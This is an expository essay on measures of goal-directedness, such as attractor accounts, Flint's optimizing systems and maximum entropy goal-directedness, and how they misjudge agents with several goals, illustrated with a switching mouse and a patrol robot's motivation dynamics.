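# Agents with several goals and measures of goal-directedness that assume one

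## What a measure with one target assumes

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. A falcon chasing prey, a heat-seeking missile and a thermostat all show it, which is why the subject has attracted both philosophers and engineers since the 1940s. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces the theory that came out of that period. Its supporters held that a system has a goal if it can reach the same outcome by different routes (plasticity) and corrects for disturbances (persistence), and that one can describe both without mentioning intentions.

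Researchers in artificial intelligence have since developed measures of how strongly a program, robot or animal aims at something. Most are one-goal measures, which score behaviour against a single state, a single region of states, or a single utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is). Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for instance, measures how much better we can predict a system if we assume it optimises a given utility function than if we assume it acts at random.

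Animals, people and machines rarely have just one goal. They pursue subgoals, which help them reach other goals. They also want different things at different times of day, and when two wants conflict, they settle for some of each. On a measure that assumes one goal, a low score may therefore mean either that a system has no goal or that it has several, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

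### A curve with two hollows

A ball sits on a track shaped like the curve y = (x² − 2)², which has two hollows, at x = √2 and x = −√2 (about 1.41 and −1.41), and a hump between them at x = 0. The track is sticky enough that the ball creeps downhill without overshooting, so its current position determines its later motion.

The state space of a system is the set of all configurations it can be in, which here is the line of possible positions. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system moves toward from a range of starting points and then stays near. This track has two attractors, one at the bottom of each hollow. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. All positions to the right of the hump form one basin, and all positions to the left form the other. A ball placed exactly on top of the hump stays there until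 something nudges it.

A one-goal measure also needs a target set, the states that count as achieving the goal. The ball and the track determine the attractors and basins, but somebody has to choose the target set, and the choice can fit badly. If the right-hand hollow is the target and the ball is released from random points between −3 and 3, it succeeds about half the time. The failures come from the choice of target rather than from any weakness in the ball's tendency to settle in a hollow.

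### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and that still tends toward the same set if it is perturbed along the way.

The definition applies to a whole physical system, including both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on. Builders, timber and a building site together make up one optimizing system, because if somebody knocks out a wall, the builders replace it and the house still gets finished. A billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where all of them come to rest.

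Flint described such systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many ways, and how severely, one can disturb the system before it loses its tendency toward the target. A self-driving car recovers if someone shifts it a little on the road, but probably not if someone scrambles the memory that holds its code. Duality is the extent to which one can separate the system into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. A robot is clearly separate from the vase it carries, but a growing tree has no such division. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as good at optimizing. The robot is easy to retarget through its memory, a ball in a valley is practically impossible to retarget, and a tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at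 once.

His first worked example is a program that computes the square root of two by sliding down the same curve as the ball. It holds a current estimate x and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. With a step size of 0.05 the rule is

x ← x − 0.05 · 4x(x² − 2).

Flint took the target to be the single number √2 and the basin to be every number the computer can store, and he stressed that one can overwrite the estimate while the program runs without changing the final answer. That is not quite right on this curve, because even this simple example of a system with one target has two attractors, √2 and −√2. Starting from 1, the estimates run 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and on toward 1.41, and starting from −1, they run through the same values with a minus sign. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1 halfway through a run that started from 1, the program still recovers from the disturbance, but it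 ends at −√2.

The slip matters little to the definition, because elsewhere Flint handled several possible end points by putting them all into one target set. He did this for a ball that may finish in any of a valley's several low points, and for a tree that grows to full size in a different final shape if it loses branches while young. If the program's target becomes {−√2, √2}, the definition applies again, but a run then counts as a success even if it gives a negative length to somebody who wanted the side of a square of area two.

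### Goals as attractors far from equilibrium

Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system, and a valley containing a robot that pushes the ball over barriers as a stronger one. Many philosophers find the first case hard to accept as an account of goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau objects with the example of a marble in a bowl. The marble is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns after a push, yet nobody thinks it wants to be at the bottom.

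Ernest Nagel, the best-known defender of the behavioural theory, tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with examples of slightly more complicated pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. Another swings above a magnet, so that two independent forces bring it back to rest. The magnetic pendulum meets Nagel's requirement if that requirement is for two independent restoring forces, yet it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

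In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the systems theorist Heylighen proposes a different criterion, defining a goal as an attractor that lies far from equilibrium. The marble at rest stays where it is without using energy, whereas a living body at 37 degrees in a cold room must keep burning fuel to hold its temperature. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, draws the contrast in terms of work. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, while a goal-directed system must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. By this criterion, neither the marble nor any of Bedau's pendulums is goal-directed.

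Heylighen's account admits a few systems that his colleagues would rather exclude. One is a convection cell, the circular flow in a pan of liquid heated from below, which also exists far from equilibrium. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, which describes the work at Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, excludes convection cells because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. The group also requires resilience, which depends partly on a large basin, but it does not yet know how large the basin has to be. So the account has no sharp lower limit, much as Flint's robustness is a matter of degree.

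Heylighen's account allows for several goals because the system compensates for disturbances only while it stays within the same basin. If a disturbance pushes it out, it heads for another attractor just as vigorously, but a measure that tracks the old attractor records only the departure. Heylighen has also defined goals more loosely. In their entry for Principia Cybernetica Web, he and Joslyn allow a goal to be a range of acceptable states, or a moving target such as an aircraft that a missile follows. According to *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, a goal is a direction in which a system moves under a variety of circumstances, and it need not be a final resting state. The narrower view remains common, however. *What does it mean to be an agent?* identifies the goal with the stable end state to which a process leads.

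### Butterfield's two conditions

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, the philosopher of physics Butterfield (2012) formally states what it takes for a goal to be an attractor. In his deliberately crude model, an individual is in state xₙ at time step n, and Hₙ is the joint history of the individual and its environment up to that step. A goal function g maps this history to the state that is the individual's goal at that step, g(Hₙ). The individual moves at random until it lands on its goal. Butterfield concedes that this hardly counts as control, since nothing steers the individual, and says that steering could be added with more notation.

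He then imposes two conditions, which one may call staying and endorsement.

- Staying: once the individual is in the state that is its goal, it remains in that state at every later step.
- Endorsement: if the individual has attained its goal at step m, so that xₘ = g(Hₘ), then g(Hₚ) = g(Hₘ) for every later step p. The goal function goes on returning the goal that the individual has attained.

Butterfield treats staying as the more important condition and endorsement as a natural addition. Together they make the goal state an attractor.

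Both conditions apply only once the system reaches its goal. Until then, the goal function can return a different state at every step without violating either. In an earlier, simpler version of the model, Butterfield makes the goal depend only on the state of the environment and assumes that the environment never changes, so the goal never changes either.

### Five ways of having several goals

The ball on the track satisfies both conditions even though it has alternative end states. It stays wherever it comes to rest, and its goal, if that is the word, does not change afterwards. In Butterfield's notation, g returns √2 for a history that begins to the right of the hump and −√2 for one that begins to the left. The ball violates a further assumption, that g returns the same state for every history. Anyone who averages over runs from different starting points with one target in mind makes this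 assumption, but Butterfield never does.

Critics of behavioural accounts of purpose have raised a related problem. In 1963, Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, so its behaviour alone does not show which of them it is waiting for. As Tugby recounts, Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals, and later critics such as Lowell Nissen made the wider objection that the theory did not allow for goals that a system never reaches.

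An agent that pursues one goal after another fails both conditions. A courier, for example, delivers a parcel to the first address on her list and then drives to the second. Endorsement fails once she hands over the parcel, because her goal is now the second address, and staying fails when she drives away. An observer who has chosen the first address as the target sees the van reliably arrive and then leave, which looks much the same as a van passing the house on its way somewhere else.

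When goals are nested, the verdict depends on which goal one examines. Suppose a traveller goes to the station to catch a train to her sister's town. Both conditions fail within minutes at the station but hold at her sister's house, at least for the length of the visit. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, describes goals as transient attractors, nested in means-end relations that connect them to the organism's self-maintenance. On this description, an agent need not stay at a goal once it gets there. The station attracts the traveller for only half an hour, so anyone measuring that attraction has to know which half-hour to look at.

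Measuring only the top goal would avoid the difficulty, but the measure would no longer distinguish the behaviours we want to tell apart. For CLEA, the top goal is survival, and everything else is subordinate to it. A falcon that hunts, one that sleeps and one that feeds its young all do equally well on survival over a single afternoon.

Context is whatever selects the current goal, such as hunger, an instruction or the time of day. For example, a thermostat with a timer might hold a room at 20 degrees until ten in the evening and at 16 degrees until morning. At ten, endorsement fails, and staying fails as the room cools. A goal can also change before it is attained. Tugby imagines that just as a mouse comes out of its hole, the cat's owner puts down some salmon, which the cat much prefers. The cat drops the hunt before it has caught anything. It has violated neither of Butterfield's conditions,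 since it never attained its first goal, yet its score for catching mice is zero. A one-goal measure therefore requires the goal to stay the same on the way to the target as well as after arrival, which is more than Butterfield requires.

The last case, in which a system trades its goals off against each other, is the hardest to see from outside. A household wants a warm room and a small gas bill. It would be most comfortable at 21 degrees and would spend least with the boiler off, and it settles at 18. The household fails when measured against either want alone, and it never reaches a state where staying or endorsement could be tested. It satisfies both conditions when measured against 18 degrees, but that description leaves out the two wants. If the goal is the stable end state, the household's goal is 18 degrees, a temperature that nobody in the house wants for its own sake. If gas then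 becomes more expensive and the room settles at 17, endorsement fails, even though the members of the household want exactly what they wanted before.

For cases like this, Principia Cybernetica Web offers its most general notion of a goal, a gradient on the state space that gives every state a degree of preference relative to the others. One such function can add warmth and money together, with a weight on each. It also suits goals that have no end point, such as Flint's example of a person working to increase a bank balance that has no upper limit. But the weights are hard to infer, because many different weightings lead to 18 degrees at a single gas price, and an observer needs to see the price change before she can narrow them down.

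### The robot with the vase

In Flint's example, a robot carries a vase to spot A and brings it back whenever somebody moves it. If somebody changes a few of the robot's memory registers, it carries the vase to spot B just as persistently. Whether this change counts as a disturbance that the robot failed to withstand depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

If the registers are part of the state, then the person perturbed the system and it did not return to its target, so it is not robust in that direction. If the registers are a setting, then there are two optimizing systems, one for each setting, and both are robust. Finally, suppose the robot itself rewrites the registers each time it puts the vase down. The change of goal is then part of the system's ordinary behaviour, not a perturbation, and the robot carries the vase from A to B and back until the battery runs out.

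A microscopic change may also break the robot, and Flint notes that there are many ways to do this. A score for how often the vase reaches A falls in the same way whether the change breaks the robot or retargets it to B. To tell the two apart, one has to move the vase again after the change and see whether the robot leaves it there or takes it to B.

### Three repairs

Researchers can adapt the apparatus of attractors and targets to an agent with several goals in three main ways. The first is to pool the agent's targets into one larger target set. For the robot, the vase then counts as delivered if it stands at A or at B. Flint does this with his valley and his tree, and it works well for alternative end states because nothing else about those systems needs changing.

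Pooling several goals into one target makes the target easier to hit. Suppose the floor is divided into 64 squares. A vase dropped at random lands on a given square with probability 1/64, which is 6 bits of improbability (log₂ 64). With two target squares the figure is 5 bits, with eight it is 3, and when every square counts it is 0. Flint discusses this extreme case with a capped bottle of water. The water stays inside, but the target set is as large as the basin, so he denies that the bottle is an optimizing system. Pooling also ignores which goal applies when. A robot told to take the vase to A gets a full score if it takes it to B instead, and so does one that visits its targets in the wrong order.

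For some questions, the pooled set is the right thing to study. The Brussels group simulates self-producing networks of reactions and perturbs them by adding or removing ingredients. Some of these networks turn into one another in cycles when perturbed, and CLEA reports that such a group of networks can be more resilient than its members. A measure with a single network as its target would miss the group's extra resilience.

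The second repair enlarges the state. One adds memory or context to the description, so that a single set of dynamics covers all the goals. The state of the robot becomes the pair (x, m), where x is the position of the vase and m is the content of the registers, and one rule says how both of them change. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, on AI systems that pursue tasks with some independence, has an equation in this spirit:

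Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δ, Eₜ).

Here Gₜ is the agent's current representation of its goal, Sₜ the state of the environment as the agent senses it, Δ the gap between intended and actual results, and Eₜ the constraints in force, such as safety rules. The goal is another variable, which the rule f updates, so a change of goal is part of the system's normal operation.

This requires the investigator to find m and its update rule, which nobody can simply read off in an animal or a large neural network. It also means that some goals are no longer attractors. For the robot that rewrites its own registers, the attractor in the larger space is the whole cycle from A to B and back, so the investigator needs some other test to pick out A and B.

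The choice of what to add to the state is also too free. Any system can be given a few idle variables that don't influence its behaviour and that reset to zero at each step. The basin then includes every possible starting value of those variables while the target stays the same size, so any score that compares the two sizes rises even though the system behaves as before. At the other extreme, one could put the complete history into the state, as Butterfield's goal function allows. A history only grows, so the system never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, has nothing to converge to.

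The third repair is to give each context c its own target set T(c) or utility function, and to score the agent's behaviour in c against that alone. Butterfield's simpler model, in which the goal depends on the environment, already has this form. The repair is nearly ideal for the thermostat with the timer. The target is 20 degrees by day and 16 by night, and the device does well on both.

It does well because the timer shows what the context is. Without a timer, somebody has to decide what counts as a context, and a long enough list makes any behaviour look purposeful. If the cat leaves the mouse for the salmon, one can say that the context changed, and one can say so again if it then leaves the salmon to stare at a wall. Tugby discusses a similar problem in the older literature. Andrew Woodfield had considered a proviso for the behavioural theory, roughly that the behaviour would have led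 to the goal if no obstacles had been present. Unless one can say independently what an obstacle is, the proviso claims only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of anything.

The contexts therefore have to be identified by something other than the behaviour they are meant to explain, such as a written instruction, the hours since the last meal, or a lamp that the experimenter turns on. Each context also needs its own starting points and disturbances, so a set of runs large enough for one target may be too small for six. None of the separate targets applies at the moment of switching between contexts.

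## A mouse that switches between cheese and water

MEG is defined precisely enough that we can work out by hand what happens to a score when an agent's goal depends on context. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In their first example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and then moves left or right.

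### Scoring one goal

The calculation starts with a candidate utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The mouse's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's average utility ranges from −1, if the mouse always walks away from the cheese, to +1, if it always reaches it.

For each of these averages, the method picks the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that attains it. For example, an average of 0.6 requires the mouse to reach the cheese 80% of the time, and the most random way to do this is to reach it 80% of the time on either side. Always reaching cheese on the left and reaching it 60% of the time on the right would give the same average, but that policy is less random. Repeating this for every average gives a family of predictions that covers every level of competence at getting cheese.

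When there is only one decision, every policy in the family chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it takes the better action more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese.

The last step is to find the member of the family that best predicts what the mouse really does, and to compare it with a guess that gives every action the same probability:

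MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and the maximum is over the policies π′ in the family for the utility function U. The sum runs over the mouse's decisions, where d is the action it takes, s is what it knows at the time and n is the number of actions available to it. E is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor in the family has β = log 2 and also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a random guess is log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is perfect and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. These scores are in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural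 logarithms. Since 0.69 nats is one bit, the second mouse has the highest score possible for a single choice between two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If they had fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would have changed the predictive accuracy for the faultless mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour would be the same.

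The constant can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They also describe a signed version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

### A second need

The following variant is invented and does not come from their paper. Cheese is now always on the left and water always on the right. The mouse is either hungry or thirsty, and it always goes left when hungry and right when thirsty.

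If the mouse is hungry half the time, it goes left half the time. A utility function that rewards cheese regardless of hunger can only predict the same frequency of left turns whether or not the mouse is hungry, and the best such prediction is one half. That is no better than a random guess, so MEG for cheese is 0, and MEG for water is 0 for the same reason.

If the mouse is hungry 80% of the time, its MEG for cheese is 0.19, the same as for the mouse that misses the cheese one time in five. The switching mouse gets what it needs every time, but its score depends entirely on how often it is hungry. The score is 0.02 if it is hungry 60% of the time and 0.37 if it is hungry 90% of the time.

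The score for water is also 0.19, because this maze has only two outcomes and a preference for water is a preference for cheese multiplied by −1. The signed version gives 0.19 for cheese and −0.19 for water, so the mouse seems to dislike water even though it drinks every time it is thirsty.

A utility function that depends on hunger fixes this. One such function gives +1 for cheese when the mouse is hungry, +1 for water when it is thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Under this function, the switching mouse makes the best choice on every trial and scores 0.69, however often it is hungry. If both mice are hungry 80% of the time, a mouse that turns left 80% of the time whatever its need scores only 0.07, even though the two have the same MEG for cheese.

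Changing how often the mouse is hungry also distinguishes the two hypotheses. Suppose the mouse is now thirsty 80% of the time. The earlier cheese hypothesis still predicts that it will go left 80% of the time, so its average log probability falls to −1.33, much worse than the −0.69 of a random guess. The hypothesis that the mouse satisfies its current need still predicts every move. MacDermott and colleagues list among MEG's limitations that it measures predictive accuracy only under the conditions the system encounters. They suggest that intervening on the system might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

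### Choosing the class of utility functions

An observer often does not know which utility function to try, so MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a class of functions as the highest score that any member achieves. This does not solve the problem of an agent with several goals, because the same function must be used in all contexts. If the class contains only a utility function for cheese and one for water, the mouse with two needs still scores 0 when it is hungry half the time and 0.19 when it is hungry 80% of the time. Adding every other utility function over the two outcomes does not raise these scores, because the only other possible preference is indifference.

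The class of utility functions therefore has to let utility depend on the context. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when an agent receives an instruction as part of its input, its goal-directedness shows fully only if utility is defined over variables that include the instruction. For the mouse, the corresponding variable is hunger, and the obvious class is all utility functions of both need and outcome.

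This class is too rich. The mouse has four deterministic policies, because it can go left or right when hungry and left or right when thirsty. For each one, the class contains a utility function that makes it uniquely best. A mouse that drinks when hungry and eats when thirsty scores 0.69, because one of these functions rewards exactly that. The table gives the scores when the mouse is hungry 80% of the time.

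| Behaviour of the mouse | Utility of cheese or water alone | Utility of satisfying the current need | Best of all functions of need and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Always goes to the water | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Drinks when hungry, eats when thirsty | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time, whatever its need | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

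In the last column, MEG measures how predictable the mouse is once its need is known. The mouse that acts at random one time in five still scores lower, but a mouse that looks after itself scores the same as one that does the reverse. The middle column separates the first mouse from the two that never change course, but only because someone who knows what hunger is wrote the function. Without the sign, the perverse mouse still gets the maximum score in that column.

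MacDermott and colleagues note that, given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. To avoid this, they define utility over other variables, such as the places an agent visits. This doesn't help in the mouse's maze, because the outcome reveals the action. It works better in a large maze, where many routes lead to the same place and a utility function over places cannot reward each turn separately.

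MacDermott and colleagues tested such a search in CliffWorld, a small simulated world where an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares to a goal in the far corner while a wind pushes it toward a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, an optimal policy's score for the actual reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because that reward pooled several targets. The score from a search over utility functions, which they represented with a neural network, stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the search found a narrower utility function that rewarded only those.

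Searching a class of functions can therefore recover a target that an over-generous description hides, but it does not reliably recover the goal the designers had in mind. In a second experiment, a policy that chose at random one time in ten scored 2.4 on the reward it was meant to optimise and 26.1 on the best function the search found. The search also guarantees only a lower bound. With a single goal square, it found 34.3, while the true reward achieved 37.8.

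### Is the goal cheese or a full stomach?

The mouse that satisfies its current need could have two goals, or the single goal of being neither hungry nor thirsty. MEG is 0.69 under either description. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this problem for the original example, asking whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat it now or only to claim it, and whether its real goal is to stave off hunger. They conclude that several goal attributions can be equally valid, and that a score measures how well a system fits a modelling framework rather than a property of the system itself.

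When a mouse has a single goal, it often makes little difference whether we measure its pursuit of cheese or of a full stomach. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of intermediate variables blocks every path in the causal diagram between an agent's decision and its target, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. If cheese is the only way to a full stomach, measuring the pursuit of cheese will therefore also detect the pursuit of fullness. When the mouse has two needs, the theorem does not apply to what it consumes alone, because thirst affects both its decision and whether a drink satisfies it, which leaves a path unblocked. The mouse scores 0.19 for what it consumes and 0.69 for being satisfied.

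Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the number does not determine which description is correct. But some descriptions are better than others. In the hot weather, one still predicted what the mouse did, while another did worse than guessing. Swapping the cheese and the water would also distinguish a taste for cheese from a habit of turning left. The choice depends on the observer only when the descriptions agree under every test one can run, as "two goals with a switch" and "one goal of satisfying the current need" do.

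Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to deal with over-rich classes by asking how common a policy is among those that optimise some reward. In one version, they draw a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's score is the probability of getting it this way, divided by the probability of drawing it directly at random. In another version, they draw sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most places, so that an agent has to plan several steps ahead to collect them.

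Their ratio has the same problem in the mouse's maze, if one counts only deterministic policies. Rewards that depend only on the outcome produce "always cheese" half the time and "always water" the other half, while a random draw produces each of the four policies a quarter of the time. Always going to the cheese therefore scores 2, and satisfying the current need scores 0. If the rewards also depend on need, all four policies are equally common whether they come from the rewards or from a random draw, so each scores 1.

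The ratio can draw on more information in longer problems. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions each, and trained classifiers to distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy took an action that left it in the same state, which optimised policies tended to avoid. This clue helps distinguish policies that pursue rewards from those that don't, but it doesn't show how many rewards a policy pursues.

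### Agents, devices and changes of mind

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) asks whether to describe a system as an agent, which optimises something, or as a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs. An observer starts with even odds on the two descriptions and updates them as the system moves. The agent hypothesis is a weighted mixture of goals. For each goal, the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise, and the observer averages over all values of ε.

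The mixture allows for uncertainty about which goal the system has, but in its basic form it assumes the system has only one, because each goal in the mixture stays in force for the whole trajectory. Suppose an observer watches the mouse for twenty trials, ten when it is hungry and ten when it is thirsty, and can see which need it has. A mixture of cheese and water gives the mouse's choices a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, because each goal predicts the wrong choice in half the trials. A device that learns one response to hunger and another to thirst gives them a probability of 1 in 121. The observer therefore concludes, at odds of about 32,000 to 1, that the mouse is a device.

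If the observer adds a third goal, satisfying the current need, the agent mixture assigns the same choices a probability of 1 in 63, and the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, say the thermostat sits on a knife edge because the two descriptions of it are about equally simple. The mouse with two needs is in a similar position, but only if the observer has thought to include the right goal.

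Chris Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that people often switch goals partway along a path. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues add a switching prior, under which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1).

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving through a grid that contained four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The observer judged the triangle to be a device when it ran in circles, but still judged it to be an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The negative log likelihood for that run, where lower is better, was 92.1 for an agent with a fixed goal, 64.5 for a device and 30.3 for an agent that may switch goals. The observer would therefore have called the triangle a device without the switching prior, but overwhelmingly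 favours an agent with it.

This is a real advance on taking the best single goal, but the test was easy, with four goals that the researchers chose by hand and one clear change of direction. They say that a system that changes goals still counts as an agent only "as long as the switches are rare". Each switch lowers the hypothesis's log prior probability by about log(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of goals. For the mouse at trial 20, with two goals, that is 3.7 nats, and each correct prediction gains at most 0.69 nats over a random guess. The mouse would have to keep to one goal for about six trials in a row to offset the switch. If hunger and thirst alternate irregularly from trial to trial, the prior doesn't help, because it doesn't account for what causes the changes.

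*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports experiments in which mice short of both food and water repeatedly chose between the two. The mice made long runs of the same choice and then suddenly switched, rather than eating until full before drinking or alternating to keep the two needs level. Each choice depended mainly on the one before. The invented mouse's rule would not fit these real mice, because when a mouse is hungry and thirsty at once, the observer has no simple context to condition on. The switching prior suits the long runs better, but it assumes that switches become rarer with time, whereas the run lengths fitted a process with a constant chance of switching.

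### One success at a time

Simon McGregor, who also worked on *Agents and Devices*, has since questioned whether behaviour can separate agents from devices at all. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system's supposed beliefs and goal together, as an imagined environment with a success signal. An ideal agent maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. McGregor and his colleagues prove that every system has some such interpretation, possibly a trivial one, and that a behaviour is uniquely best for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic.

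The proof uses an environment in which the system cannot succeed unless it does exactly what it actually does. This is the over-rich class again, and all four deterministic mice qualify, each with a purpose tailored to its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an interpretation would often be useful, but their framework cannot rank it below a better one. Their mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that the link with determinism can break when memory is limited. A driver who cannot remember which junctions he has passed may do best to turn off at random, so an observer who took randomness for a lack of purpose would misjudge him.

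Even an agent with a single goal can appear to change goals in this framework. In one of their examples, an agent either succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, say with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The ideal agent always takes B, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing left to gain. Someone who started measuring at the second step would see the agent pass up success nine times in ten.

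All of this concerns one kind of success at a time, so a mouse that needs both food and water can have an interpretation only if somebody first combines the two needs into a single success signal. McGregor and colleagues leave multiple goals to future work.

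## A patrol robot with competing tasks

Engineers have already built agents with several goals. *A Dynamical System for Prioritizing and Coordinating Motivations* (Reverdy and Koditschek, 2017) presents a controller for a robot that has to keep visiting several places, as a night watchman does. Unlike the invented mouse, which got hungry or thirsty whatever it did, this robot changes its own priorities by moving, because a place becomes less urgent as the robot approaches it and more urgent as the robot leaves. Every equation is known, so one can compare a measure's result with how the robot works.

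### The equations

The case that Reverdy and Koditschek analyse has two locations, a₁ = (1, 0) on the right and a₂ = (−1, 0) on the left. The robot's position x changes according to

dx/dt = m₁(a₁ − x) + m₂(a₂ − x).

Each bracket is a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point on the floor. In the first field, every arrow points to a₁ and is as long as the distance to it. The numbers m₁ and m₂, which lie between 0 and 1, are the robot's motivations for the two tasks. The remainder, m₀ = 1 − m₁ − m₂, is undecided. The robot heads straight for a₁ when m₁ = 1, and for the midpoint when the two motivations are equal.

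Each task also has an urgency v, which follows half the squared distance to its location:

dv₁/dt = λ(½|x − a₁|² − v₁).

The rate λ determines how closely the urgency keeps up with the robot's movements, so 1/λ is a lag. The urgencies then drive the motivations:

dm₁/dt = K v₁ m₀(1 + m₁) − m₁/(K v₁) − σ m₁m₂.

The equations for v₂ and m₂ are the same with the subscripts 1 and 2 exchanged. The gain K sets how strongly urgency acts on motivation, and σ sets how strongly the tasks compete.

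The last equation comes from a model of how honeybee swarms choose a nest site, in which m₁ is the share of scouts committed to the first site. Undecided scouts commit to it on their own or because committed scouts recruit them, and both happen faster if the site is good. Committed scouts sometimes give up, especially on a poor site. The term with σ describes stop signals, in which scouts for one site wrestle scouts for the other until those scouts abandon their site. In the robot, the same terms describe competition inside a single decision maker.

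Stop signals make the robot stubborn. Thompson and Reverdy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Recurrent Rendezvous Using Drive-Based Motivation*, use a simpler equation that makes this easy to see:

dm/dt = σ(1 − m²)(m + 3α), where α = (v₁ − v₂)/(v₁ + v₂).

Here a single number m runs from −1 (entirely for the second task) to 1 (entirely for the first). When m is close to 1, it falls only if α is below −1/3, which means that v₂ is more than twice v₁. A robot committed to one task therefore starts to shift toward the other only when the other is more than twice as urgent. The original equation has the same threshold when the gain is very high.

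### One round trip

In a numerical solution of the original equations with σ = 8, very high gain and no lag, the robot makes a regular round trip. It crosses the midpoint going right with m₁ at about 0.86 and m₂ at about 0.14. The two locations are equally urgent there, but the robot's existing motivation keeps it going. About an eighth of the way from the midpoint to a₁, m₁ peaks at about 0.88 and begins to fall.

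The robot turns back about a third of the way from the midpoint to a₁. By then a₂ is about four times as urgent as a₁. The motivation for a₁ is still twice the motivation for a₂, but a₂ is twice as far away, so its arrow is twice as long and the two pulls cancel. As m₂ keeps growing, the robot moves left, crosses the midpoint with m₂ at about 0.86, and turns back at the matching point on the other side. A full round takes about 2.8 units of time. One unit is the time a robot with a single undivided motivation takes to cover 63% of the remaining distance.

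Reverdy and Koditschek describe their robot as navigating to the two locations, but under these settings it never gets near either. *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks* (Reverdy, Vasilopoulos and Koditschek, 2021) tested the controller on physical robots, and a wheeled robot likewise stayed about two metres from the radio beacons that marked its goals. The trials suggest that changing σ adjusts this distance.

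### Getting stuck in the middle

At the midpoint, the two urgencies are equal. If the motivations are equal too, the pulls cancel and the robot stays where it is, a state Reverdy and Koditschek call deadlock. Deadlock exists at every parameter setting, so what matters is whether a small deviation from it dies out or grows.

They prove that when σ is above 6 and there is no lag, deadlock becomes unstable as 1/K falls below a critical value ε, the solution between 0 and ½ of

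4(2 − σ)ε² − 4(2 − σ)ε + (6 − σ) = 0.

For σ = 8 this gives ε ≈ 0.092, so the gain has to exceed about 10.9. At that gain a Hopf bifurcation occurs, meaning that a resting state loses its stability and a small limit cycle appears around it. A limit cycle is a closed path in state space that nearby paths approach. Below the critical gain, urgency has too little influence to separate the motivations, and the robot settles at the midpoint.

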